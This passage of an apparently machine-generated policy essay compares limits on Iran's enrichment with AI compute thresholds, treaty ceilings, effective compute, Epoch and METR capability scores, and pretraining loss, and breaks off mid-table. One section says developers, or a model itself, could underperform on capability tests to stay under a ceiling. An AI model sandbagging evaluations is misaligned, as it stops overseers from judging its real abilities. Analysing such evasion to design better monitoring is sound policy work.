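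Albright (2014), a former weapons inspector, told Congress that a sound deal needed longer breakout times, stronger inspection and answers about past weapons work. The Arms Control Association similarly judges any new agreement by whether it lengthens the time to a bomb and whether inspectors would detect cheating soon enough for others to respond. On that view, a one-year breakout time gives others a full year to respond only if inspectors detect the breakout as soon as it begins.

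The 60 per cent stock made secret sites a much more serious problem. A hidden plant would need thousands of IR-1s running for a year to enrich enough natural uranium for one bomb, whereas about 150 machines, each rated at 10 SWU a year, could do it in a month starting from 60 per cent.

### Strikes, sanctions and stalled talks

Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites on 13 June 2025, and the United States later joined. The 12-day campaign destroyed or badly damaged Iran's known enrichment plants, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). On 12 June, Iran had declared another enrichment plant, at Isfahan. Inspectors were due to visit it the next day but never got there. In November 2026 the IAEA still did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it contained nuclear material.

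UN sanctions returned that September, after Britain, France and Germany used a clause in the 2015 deal. The clause restored the old Security Council resolutions unless the Council voted within 30 days to keep the sanctions lifted, so Russia and China could not veto their return. The Council had been due to end its consideration of Iran's nuclear programme a few weeks later. Iran maintains that the return of the resolutions has no legal basis.

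The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026. Xinhua's *Tehran never leaves negotiating table, ready to engage in talks* (2026) dates the ceasefire to 8 April and a memorandum between Iran and the United States to 18 June. The memorandum gave them until 17 August to reach a final agreement on the nuclear programme and sanctions, and they missed the deadline. In September the IAEA's board reported Iran to the Security Council for non-compliance. By 19 November inspectors had been unable to track Iran's highly enriched uranium for about 18 months, according to a statement by four Western governments in Israel National News' *Iran's enriched uranium raises alarm as Western powers demand inspections* (2026). Iran, Russia and China said in a joint statement on 18 November that full inspections could resume only after attacks and threats against Iran ended.

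Without knowing how much uranium Iran has or which centrifuges still work, no one can reliably calculate a breakout time. The talks have focused largely on the uranium stock. American officials said the June memorandum required Iran to at least dilute its enriched uranium (AP's *US officials say Iran deal calls for diluting uranium at minimum* (2026)). In November the secretary of Iran's Supreme National Security Council repeated that none of it would go abroad, as RFE/RL's *Iranian Security Chief Insists Enriched Uranium Won't Leave Country* reported. Sputnik's *US, Iran Nearing Preliminary Nuclear Deal* (2026) cited an Al Arabiya report of a Qatari and Pakistani proposal to restore the 3.67 per cent limit on enrichment.

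Diluting Iran's 440.9 kg of 60 per cent enriched uranium to 3.67 per cent with natural uranium would produce about 8,800 kg, or 13,000 kg as hexafluoride, which is more than forty times the 2015 ceiling. Each bomb would then take about fifteen times as much further enrichment as it would from the 60 per cent material, but Iran would still have enough uranium for more than ten bombs. The 2015 deal had required Iran to sell any excess abroad or dilute it to natural uranium.

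The talks had stalled over the uranium stock by 21 November, according to Webindia123's *Iran-US negotiations stalled over uranium enrichment dispute, mediators warn of renewed conflict* (2026). Iranian foreign minister Abbas Araghchi said in an interview, which Iranian state media quoted on 6 December, that Iran was ready to negotiate if the United States was sincere, and also ready for another war.

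## Training operations and chips as limits on AI, 2022–2026

A limit on AI can apply to chips, much as the Iran deal limited centrifuges, or to the operations (FLOP) that the chips perform in training. The United States began restricting exports of fast AI chips to China in October 2022. A year later it adopted a reporting rule based on training FLOP, and the European Union and California then set their own FLOP thresholds. Several groups of researchers have drafted treaties that would include an arms ceiling, which none of these measures does.

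### Counting the operations

A language model consists mostly of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. It learns from text divided into tokens, which are words or parts of words. When the model predicts a token, each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more operations for each, which gives the usual rule:

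C ≈ 6 × P × D

C is the training compute in FLOP, P the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens.

The Chinese company DeepSeek released its model DeepSeek-V3 in December 2024. The model has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for any one token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. Its training compute was therefore about

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

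Guidelines from the European Commission (2025) give the formula for training operations for "dense" models, which use every parameter for every token. A model like DeepSeek-V3 uses only some of its parameters for each token, so P, the parameter count in the formula, has to mean the active parameters. Counting all 671 billion would give 6.0 × 10²⁵ operations, which is eighteen times the figure for active parameters and well above the EU's main threshold of 10²⁵.

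Developers can also count training operations from their hardware records by multiplying the number of chips by the running time in seconds, the chip's peak speed and the fraction of that speed achieved. In one of the Commission's examples, a model took 370,000 chip-hours on Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip with a peak speed of 989 trillion operations per second. At half that speed, the total is about 6.6 × 10²³ FLOP.

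Like standard displacement, training compute depends on rules about what to leave out. The Commission's general rule is to count any compute that adds to the model's capabilities. If a developer generates 100 private training examples with another model and keeps the best ten, the compute for all 100 counts. Failed experiments and safety tests do not count. In distillation, where a smaller model is trained on the outputs of a "parent" model, the compute used to train the parent does not count either, so the smaller model can benefit from a huge training run that is missing from its own total.

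The Commission accepts estimates that the developer believes are accurate to within 30 per cent. A developer could report 8 × 10²⁴ operations in good faith when the true figure was 1.04 × 10²⁵. That margin is wide by the standards of the naval treaties, but the thresholds in current laws and treaty proposals are usually ten or a hundred times apart.

### Triggers and ceilings

A trigger is a level above which a developer takes on duties, such as reporting or safety testing. A ceiling is a level above which training is forbidden. All three of these legal thresholds are triggers:

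| Rule | Threshold | Main duties | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order of October 2023 | 10²⁶ FLOP | Report to the government | Revoked in January 2025 |
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ FLOP | Notify the Commission, test the model, reduce serious risks, report incidents | In force |
| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ FLOP | Publish safety information, report serious incidents | In force since January 2026 |

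The American order also had a reporting threshold based on speed. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), the order required reports on clusters that had fast internal connections and could perform more than 10²⁰ operations per second. This is the capacity of about 100,000 H100s.

The EU's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP has capabilities matching the most advanced models. Its developer can contest the presumption, and the Commission can apply the same duties to a model below the threshold. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The EU amended the act that summer, but Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) describes a delay to the rules on high-risk uses as the most important change. Another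 law firm, DLA Piper (2026), notes that the rules for general-purpose models remain in place. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) still listed the 10²⁵ threshold as in force in September.

A fixed compute threshold covers more models every year because developers keep using more compute. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts how many models will be covered by projecting the total compute used for AI and dividing it among models of different sizes, based on how it was divided in earlier years.

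| Training compute | Models in April 2025 | Forecast for the end of 2028 | 90 per cent range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 10²⁵ FLOP | about 30 | 165 | 103–306 |
| Above 10²⁶ FLOP | 2 | 81 | 45–148 |

These figures include models that EU law would not cover, such as those sold only in China. They leave out models that other companies have modified, some of which the law might cover.

A trigger can also rise with the size of the largest training run to date. Kumar and Manning expect only 14 to 16 new models a year to come within a factor of ten of the largest run. Such a trigger would keep a regulator's workload steady, but it would be useless as a ceiling, because each record-breaking run would raise the limit for the next one.

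### The proposed treaty ceilings

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, July 2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements on AI. Four of them give numbers: the draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025); the plan for a "pause button" in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025); *A Narrow Path* (Andrea Miotti and colleagues); and *Keep the Future Human* (Anthony Aguirre).

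| Proposal | Training forbidden above | Cluster forbidden above | Licence or monitoring required above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10²⁴ FLOP | – | 10²² FLOP, or a cluster of 16 H100s |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10²⁵ FLOP | – | – |
| *A Narrow Path* | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10¹⁹ FLOP/s | 10²⁵ FLOP, or 10¹⁷ FLOP/s |
| *Keep the Future Human* | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁰ FLOP/s | 10²⁵ FLOP, or 10¹⁸ FLOP/s |

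The highest proposed ceiling on training operations is a thousand times the lowest. Training DeepSeek-V3 took more than three times as many operations as Scher and colleagues would allow, but only about a three-hundredth of what the last two proposals would allow.

The two kinds of ceiling also interact. A cluster running continuously at 10¹⁹ FLOP/s would need more than three years to reach 10²⁷ FLOP, so in *A Narrow Path* the limit on speed would usually stop a developer before the limit on training did. At 10²⁰ FLOP/s, the limit in *Keep the Future Human*, a cluster would get there in 116 days, so both limits would matter.

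### Three levels and sixteen chips

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute want to stop anyone from building AI that far exceeds human ability until it can be done safely. Their draft puts the United States and China in charge and divides training into three levels.

Anyone may train a model with less than 10²² FLOP without asking permission. Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, the developer must report the run in advance, hand over its code and data for inspection, and use only training methods on an approved list. On-site American and Chinese inspectors must both approve the run in writing. Training above 10²⁴ FLOP is forbidden, with exemptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars.

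They would have preferred to limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training. They set the ceiling below the compute used to train leading models in 2025 because they do not know where danger begins, and because better algorithms would let developers build stronger models with the same compute. They cite the Washington naval treaty, which made its parties scrap battleships, as a precedent for a ceiling below existing levels.

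The draft also requires any cluster with more computing power than sixteen H100s to be in a declared facility open to inspection. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals would own that many. The sixteen-chip cutoff is meant to match the lowest training threshold. Scher and colleagues calculate that sixteen H100s would take 7.3 days to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴.

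The calculation is correct on their assumptions, which they call optimistic. Chips can work with numbers of different lengths, and an H100 handles 8-bit numbers twice as fast as 16-bit ones. At 8 bits its peak speed is about 1,980 trillion operations per second. If sixteen of them achieve half of that, they do about 1.58 × 10¹⁶ operations per second together, and

10²² ÷ (1.58 × 10¹⁶) ≈ 632,000 seconds, or 7.3 days

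With 16-bit numbers and the same efficiency, the times would double to about two weeks for the monitoring threshold and four years for the ceiling. An undeclared cluster of the permitted size could therefore pass the threshold fairly easily but would take years to reach the ceiling.

Number length also matters when counting operations. The Commission counts an 8-bit operation and a 16-bit operation equally. Scher and colleagues count either the actual number of operations or the equivalent number of 16-bit operations, whichever is higher, so a developer could not lower its total by switching to longer or shorter numbers.

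### Chips as the unit

Chips differ in speed, so most proposals convert them into a standard unit. One H100-equivalent is 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, and a chip rated at twice that speed counts as two. This weighted index has only one factor, speed, so it is much easier to agree on than the tank scores of the 1970s. But it leaves out memory and the speed of the connections between chips, which also affect how well the chips train a large model. Scher and colleagues partly correct for this by also limiting a cluster's total memory.

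The American export rules use a related measure that multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the length of the numbers in bits. An H100 scores 989 × 16, or 15,824, and its 8-bit speed gives almost the same score. The rules of October 2022 restricted chips that scored 4,800 or more and could exchange data with other chips above a set rate. Nvidia responded by designing the H800 to fit the limit, as navies had done with 10,000-ton cruisers. The H800 calculated about as fast as the H100 but had slower connections, and DeepSeek trained V3 on H800s. In October 2023 the United States dropped the condition about connections, which brought the H800 under the restrictions.

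Inspectors can count chips and check their serial numbers. Under the draft treaty, each party would update a register of its larger clusters at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any AI chips. Finding undeclared chips is harder. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that owned them, but could match only 15 per cent of the chips to particular data centres. They think the owners of perhaps a million chips could not be identified even with more work.

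They also judge that satellites can reliably spot an unhidden data centre with about 10,000 H100s or more, but are much less reliable below that size. Whether this is good enough depends on the ceiling. At half their 16-bit speed, 10,000 H100s would take more than six years to reach 10²⁷ FLOP, but only a little over two days to reach 10²⁴. The strictest ceiling therefore requires governments to find much smaller sites than satellites reliably reveal, so the proposal for it also relies on sales records, whistleblowers and inspections.

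Inspectors who have found the chips still need to know what the chips are doing. Ansari describes software that identified AI training with 95 per cent accuracy from measurements such as power use and network traffic, but researchers have not systematically tested it against operators who try to disguise their work. H100s already contain counters that record operations, but Nvidia built these for finding faults, and they are not secure against tampering by the chip's owner. By one estimate, secure meters would take 18 months to four years to develop, and it would take another four years before enough chips had them.

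### Idle and stored chips

An idle chip counts towards a limit on chips but not towards a limit on training operations, because it performs none. The draft treaty also treats broken, surplus and retired chips as working until officials certify that they have been destroyed. This avoids the relabelling problem that retired nuclear warheads raise.

Suppose a country owns 100,000 H100s, with 60,000 in use and 40,000 in a warehouse. A limit on chips in use would count 60,000, and the country could increase its computing power by two thirds once it had the buildings and electricity to run the rest. A limit on all chips would count 100,000 from the start.

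Counting stored chips does not prevent a country from using them if it abandons the treaty. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that keeping the chips could make breakout quick. If governments destroyed the chips and dismantled the factories that make them, rebuilding might take a decade or more, but Scher and colleagues chose to keep the chips so that people could go on using existing AI models.

### Limits on a run, a cluster or a country

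A treaty could limit each training run, each cluster or a country's whole stock of chips. This table shows what each limit would allow a country with 100,000 H100s to do in a year, if the chips ran at half their 16-bit speed throughout.

| Limit | What the country could still do in a year |
|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP for each run | About 1,560 training runs at the limit |
| 10¹⁹ FLOP/s for each cluster | About ten runs of 1.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, one on each cluster |
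| 100,000 H100-equivalents for the country | One run of 1.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP |

A limit on each training run restricts the size of a model but leaves a country free to buy more chips, train more models and use them as heavily as it likes. A cluster limit restricts how quickly a developer can train a large model in one place. The developer can compensate by training for longer, and the limit is weaker if separate clusters can work on the same model. The draft treaty therefore treats chips with fast connections as one cluster even when they are in different buildings.

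A limit on a country's total stock of chips restricts both training and use, but it lets the country put them all into one training run. None of the four proposals gives a figure for such a limit, though Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest quotas on chip production, which would slow the stock's growth.

The choice of unit would also affect rivals differently. An equal limit on national chip stocks would require only the countries above it to give up expensive equipment. A low limit on each training run would let the leading country keep its chips but remove the advantage they gave it in building larger models. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their treaty would give up the American lead in AI.

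### Computing after training

The main objection to all limits on training is that a model can also improve when it computes for longer after training. It can reason through more steps before answering, or produce many answers and choose the best. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, argues that this could defeat regulation by training compute. He cites estimates that ten times as much computing at the time of use often helps about as much as three to ten times as much pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training. He suggests a rough formula:

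effective power of ten = power of ten for training + 0.7 × power of ten for extra computing in use

Suppose a developer trains a model with 10²⁴ FLOP and then lets it use 10,000 times the normal computing for each answer. Since 10,000 is 10⁴, the formula gives 24 + 0.7 × 4 = 26.8. The model would perform roughly like one trained with 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, although its training stayed within all four ceilings.

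Ord writes that using more computing per answer helps most with problems whose answers are easy to check, such as mathematics and programming. Many methods stop producing gains after a certain point, though he reports that OpenAI's o3 model made use of 10,000 times as much computing as the company's smallest reasoning model. If every answer takes 100 times as much computing, the same chips can handle only a hundredth as many tasks. A limit on the national stock of chips would therefore restrict this kind of improvement, but a limit on training runs would not.

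Regulators could add the computing used to run a model to the total, but Ord points out that they would then be regulating how people used the model instead of the model itself. The same model might go from below the limit to above it within a day. He also considers a lower training threshold for models specially trained to benefit from long reasoning, which he thinks would be workable but less clear-cut.

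A similar gap arises when a developer improves a model that someone else has already trained, because the new work may need little compute. Scher and colleagues estimate that by mid-2025 there were 50 to 100 models above their ceiling, many of which their developers had released for anyone to download. Since nobody could recall those models, the draft treaty instead forbids any further training run on them above 10²³ FLOP, which would still allow small modifications.

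### Compute as a first filter

Supporters of compute thresholds accept much of this. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's research centre, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) concede that the link between pretraining compute and capability has weakened, but they still consider compute the best measure available before anyone has used the model. Developers have to reserve chips in advance for an expensive run, so they normally know one to three weeks before the main training begins whether they will cross a threshold. Cloud companies can check the figure from their own records without seeing the model. Al Ramiah and colleagues add that tests of dangerous capabilities can miss dangers the testers have not thought of.

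Erben and colleagues would use compute to select the 10 to 20 most advanced models for a closer look. They recommend raising the EU threshold from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ FLOP, since the current one already covers older models that probably pose no serious risk. By Kumar and Manning's median forecast, a 10²⁶ threshold would cover 81 models by the end of 2028, so it would soon need raising again.

This is a good defence of a trigger but a weaker one of a ceiling. If a harmless model exceeds a trigger, its developer has to do extra testing and paperwork, whereas a ceiling would stop the model from being built. If a dangerous model stays below the EU threshold, the Commission can still designate it individually. A treaty would need a similar way to respond to an unexpectedly dangerous model below its ceiling. The draft by Scher and colleagues lets the head of its technical body lower the training limits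 immediately in an emergency, but the change lapses after thirty days unless both the United States and China approve it.

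## Effective compute and capability scores, 2023–2026

A ceiling of 10²⁵ FLOP stays the same while researchers learn to get more out of each operation. Two other units, effective compute and capability scores, are meant to correct for this. A capability score measures what the finished model can do.

### Adjusting operations for better algorithms

Effective compute is a product:

effective compute = training compute × algorithmic efficiency

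Efficiency is 1 in a chosen reference year. If a later method reaches the same performance with a third of the operations, its efficiency is 3.

Suppose a treaty caps training at 10²⁵ FLOP and efficiency triples every year. After two years, a developer at the cap can build a model that would have taken 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP when the treaty began. If the treaty instead capped effective compute at 10²⁵ FLOP, the developer could use only about 1.1 × 10²⁴ actual FLOP by then.

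Researchers compare models from different years that perform equally well to estimate how much less compute the later ones needed. The usual estimate is close to a threefold reduction a year. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, cites a 2024 estimate by Ho and colleagues of about threefold. Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney (2025), in *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling*, cite a range of two- to sixfold. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) derives a rate from models' scores on many tests and finds it consistent with earlier work.

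| Yearly gain in efficiency | What 10²⁵ FLOP is worth after two years | After five years |
|---|---|---|
| Twofold | 4 × 10²⁵ | 3.2 × 10²⁶ |
| Threefold | 9 × 10²⁵ | 2.4 × 10²⁷ |
| Sixfold | 3.6 × 10²⁶ | 7.8 × 10²⁸ |

The highest and lowest figures differ by a factor of 9 after two years and 243 after five, so negotiators could not safely write a fixed yearly adjustment into a treaty.

A single efficiency figure may not hold for models of different sizes. A model's error in predicting text usually falls as a small negative power of its training compute, C. Suppose the avoidable part of the error falls as C^(−0.057) with an old method and as C^(−0.060) with a new one. The new method could then match an old run of 10²⁰ FLOP with 10 times less compute, and an old run of 10²⁵ FLOP with about 18 times less. Researchers often do not know whether a new method's advantage changes with scale because,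 as Barnett notes, only some papers that introduce a new method test it at large scale.

### Effective compute in company policy

In its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, the AI company Anthropic required new safety tests after each fourfold rise in effective compute. Ellis-Mohr and colleagues cite estimates that leading models' training compute grows four- to fivefold a year. If efficiency also triples each year, effective compute grows twelve- to fifteenfold, and a developer would have to run new tests every six or seven months. A fourfold rise in training compute alone would take ten months to a year.

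The July 2026 version has a threshold based on the speed of progress. According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), Anthropic meets it if the company observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and AI is a plausible cause. In an amended securities filing on 10 November, Anthropic said it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models.

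METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, studied Anthropic's progress with access to internal data. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that METR found a 1.9-fold acceleration in progress on the company's internal capability index and thought AI probably drove much of it. Cotra reasons that algorithmic progress must have accelerated by more than that, perhaps 2.5 to 3 times, because algorithms are only one of the two factors in effective compute. If Anthropic's algorithmic efficiency had previously tripled every year, it would now be growing 16- to 27-fold a year. Outsiders do not know the company's earlier rate, so this is only an illustration, but it suggests how quickly an agreed conversion between actual and effective compute could go out of date.

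### What an inspector would need

An inspector can calculate training compute from hardware records. To measure the efficiency of the algorithms, the inspector also needs the developer's methods and a reference task on which to compare them with older ones. The result depends on the task. Suppose a new method matches the old one with a sixth of the compute in programming and half the compute in translation. A run of 10²⁵ FLOP using the new method then counts as 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP of effective compute if the reference task is programming, and 2 × 10²⁵ if it is translation.

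Developers guard these methods closely. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers". American and Chinese inspectors would have even more trouble getting such information from each other's companies.

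Independent evaluators might confirm a figure without publishing the methods behind it. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic plans to give several outside organisations access comparable to what its own risk teams have. It also proposes publishing how it divides its compute among uses, which would help with the physical compute half of the calculation.

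### The compute behind new algorithms

A treaty might try to slow algorithmic progress by limiting the chips available for research. Barnett, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, tested this idea on 36 innovations used to pretrain two open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each one, he used the original paper to estimate the total operations in its experiments and the speed of the hardware.

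Many innovations required very little compute. The 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind modern language models, used about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP on a single machine with eight chips. Sixteen H100s at half their 16-bit speed could do that much work in about an hour and a half. A quarter of the innovations needed almost no operations, though some of these needed many chips briefly.

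Barnett found that capping compute at the amount used to train GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, would still have allowed about half the algorithmic innovations studied. So would a cap of eight H100s, and the strictest draft treaty lets anyone own 16 without declaring them. Caps on hardware alone are therefore unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically, and a fixed ceiling on training operations would allow more capable models as algorithms improved.

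The study leaves out failed experiments and the secret methods of leading companies, so the research may have used far more compute than the study's figures show. But researchers under a cap would learn to use less. Among innovations that used a significant amount of compute, the amount has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year. If the trend continues, the typical innovation of 2028 will need about 1,000 H100s, and a cap at that level could slow progress.

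Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, gives more weight to research compute. He uses a model in which software progress is proportional to

(research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

On this formula, cutting research compute by 90 per cent while labour stays the same would cut the rate of progress by about 65 per cent. He attributes less than half of Anthropic's acceleration to AI itself, after allowing for the extra research compute the company would have wanted. METR's estimate is 80 per cent. The two studies are compatible because a cap can delay an innovation without preventing it. Tadepalli's result strengthens the case for limiting a company's total research compute, which a limit on each training run would leave uncapped.

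### Merging many tests into one score

Developers usually measure capability with benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions or tasks. According to Epoch AI, benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, meaning that the best models all score so high that their scores no longer show which is better. The Epoch Capabilities Index puts old and new benchmarks on one scale.

Epoch AI's *Methodology* borrows a technique from educational testing, where examiners compare students who sat different papers. It assumes that

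expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D is the test's difficulty and α is a slope that sets how sharply the test separates models. A model scores 50 per cent when its capability equals the test's difficulty. Epoch estimates all three quantities together from the results, so it can compare two models that never took the same test. It sets the scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, 130 points and OpenAI's GPT-5 150.

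Two benchmarks of equal difficulty, 145.4, show what the slope does. The last row applies Epoch's formula to the current record.

| Model's index score | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |
| 174 | 91% | more than 99% |

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest capability score, which *The Epoch Brief* of 11 November 2026 put at 174, five points above the previous best. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied it days later. In September, Epoch AI had estimated that the best score was rising by about 14 points a year. An earlier Epoch AI analysis found that progress had sped up mainly in programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers automatically, so other abilities may not have improved as fast.

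A high score does not guarantee good work outside the tests. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models tasks from Epoch's own work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

### Measuring capability in human hours

METR expresses capability as a time horizon, the length of task that a model would complete half the time. Length here means how long the task takes a human expert, however fast the model works. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. METR pays skilled people to do most of the tasks, which come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages their successful times. It then gives each model tools, runs it several times on every task and checks for cheating. Finally, it fits a curve to the results:

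chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the length of the task, h is the model's time horizon and β sets how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer. If h is 12 hours and β is 1, the model succeeds on half of 12-hour tasks, 80 per cent of 3-hour tasks and 20 per cent of 48-hour tasks.

Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that in METR's 20 November update, recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the time horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* suggests a similar rate. It equates five points with about one doubling of the time horizon when the index began, so 14 points a year would mean a doubling about every four months.

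Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that the capabilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. METR had to add much longer and more open-ended tasks (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). In one, models designed new tests for AI systems, none of which METR's staff considered useful. In another, models judged philosophical arguments less well than people did. A computer can't simply mark such work right or wrong, so the results depend more on human judges.

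The earlier set was already running short of tasks hard enough for leading models. In March, METR (2026) had about 230 tasks, none longer than 30 hours, and a leading model's result could depend on a few of them. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of 12 hours, but excluding the tasks that METR had made public reduced it to just over seven. METR also recalculated the horizon as if the model had never failed a task shorter than 15 minutes. The better record made the fitted curve steeper, which lowered the horizon from 12 hours to nine.

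Changing the tasks also alters the scores of models that have not changed. When METR (2026) adopted a larger set of tasks in January, the time horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35 and 57 per cent, while GPT-5's rose by 55 per cent.

The trend is more reliable than any single score. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that plausible errors in the human task times could raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3, but changed the doubling time by less than 10 per cent. At the current pace, horizons grow by a factor of 2.3 in about four months. But equal multiples of task length are not equal steps in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for models than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

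### Capability as a ceiling

Governments worry about capability, so limiting it directly is attractive. A ceiling of 160 on Epoch's index would not allow more capable models as algorithms improved. It would also cover gains from reinforcement learning and longer reasoning, which a ceiling on training operations can miss.

But nobody knows a model's score until the model exists. A developer could finish an expensive run in good faith and find that it had built an illegal model, which a thief could copy before anyone deleted it. Forecasts help somewhat. Kaplan (2026) notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that pretraining loss can predict a model's strength after pretraining, though later training adds more. A treaty could also require developers to stop and test at intervals, as Anthropic's fourfold trigger did. METR's evaluations typically take at least one to two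 weeks, a tolerable delay in a training run that lasts months.

The scale itself would be harder to fix in a treaty. Epoch recalculates all scores together as new results arrive, so an unchanged model's score could rise from 159.8 to above 160. The parties could freeze the tests and the formula, but models would eventually score near the maximum on the frozen tests. A model that rose from 174 to 184 on Epoch's scale would gain only about five percentage points on one of the two benchmarks in the table and less than one on the other.

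A ceiling would also give developers a reason to score low on tests. Today they have reason to score as high as they can, and Epoch AI warns that some train their models to do well on particular benchmarks. Under a ceiling, they could instead give the model poor tools, cut off its reasoning early or train it to fail recognisable questions. A model might also underperform without its developer intending it. Keeping the questions secret would make them harder to recognise, but a government would then have to accept its own company's result on a test it could not examine.

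START I addressed a similar incentive by setting minimum warhead counts based on throw-weight. An AI treaty could likewise presume that a model has at least the capability typical of its training compute, even if it scores lower. That would limit the gain from cheating, but it would make the ceiling depend on compute again.

Honest testers can also get different scores from the same model, because its performance depends on the software around it. METR tries several sets of tools before a full evaluation and adjusts them to remove avoidable failures. If someone writes better tools a month later, a model that scored below the ceiling could exceed it without further training.

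A general score can also hide a dangerous speciality. Epoch AI acknowledges that highly specialised models may score low on its index despite being very capable in their field. It publishes separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity, and a treaty could set sublimits on such scores. A ceiling on a general score could also forbid models that do well in tests but are much less useful in practice. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons extrapolated from Epoch's scores with internal data from OpenAI and Google. At 80 per cent reliability, the extrapolated horizons were 33 and 41 times as long as those the companies saw in real work.

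The weighted indices of armies had much the same problem, because a second panel of experts could reverse the ranking of two divisions by changing the weights. Epoch infers its weights from test results instead of asking a panel, which makes them easier to defend. But someone still has to choose the tests, and a government whose models excelled at programming would have good reason to object if most of the tests were for programming.

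## Pretraining loss as a proposed common limit, November and December 2026

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for AI companies to slow development together. The German site KIberblick noted in *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026) that this left open how to measure the pace. Anthropic suggested three measurements that September: how much AI research AI itself does, how well the company can oversee its AI agents, and how it divides its computing power. None of them measures how strong a model is. On 22 November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed using pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text. Unlike a capability index, it does not depend on a choice of tasks, but someone still has to choose the text.

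### Predicting the next word

In pretraining, a language model learns to predict each token of a text from the tokens before it, giving every possible next token a probability. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains how to calculate the loss. Testers give the model text it has not seen and look up the probability p that it gave to each token that actually came next. Then

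loss = average of −ln(p)

Suppose the text is "The fleet returned to port", each word is one token, and two invented models have already read "The fleet".

| Next word | Model A's probability | −ln(p) | Model B's probability | −ln(p) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| returned | 10% | 2.30 | 20% | 1.61 |
| to | 80% | 0.22 | 90% | 0.11 |
| port | 25% | 1.39 | 50% | 0.69 |
| Average (loss) | | 1.30 | | 0.80 |

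Model B predicts better, so its loss is lower. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, which gives 3.7 for A and 2.2 for B. On average, B's predictions are as uncertain as a choice among 2.2 equally likely words. Researchers also call the loss log-perplexity.

Better prediction also compresses text into less space. A token takes about 1.43 bits at a loss of 0.99 and about 1.10 bits at 0.76. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that the many techniques of modern AI mostly harness intelligence that comes from training one such compressor on a huge amount of data. He also thinks that tests of particular skills go out of date quickly, whereas loss has remained the same measure for years and has been a reliable sign of new abilities.

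### OpenAI's figures

Pachocki's post gave OpenAI's own values for the first time. OpenAI measured them on its internal code. The perplexities in the table follow from the losses.

| Model | Loss | Perplexity | What Pachocki links to it |
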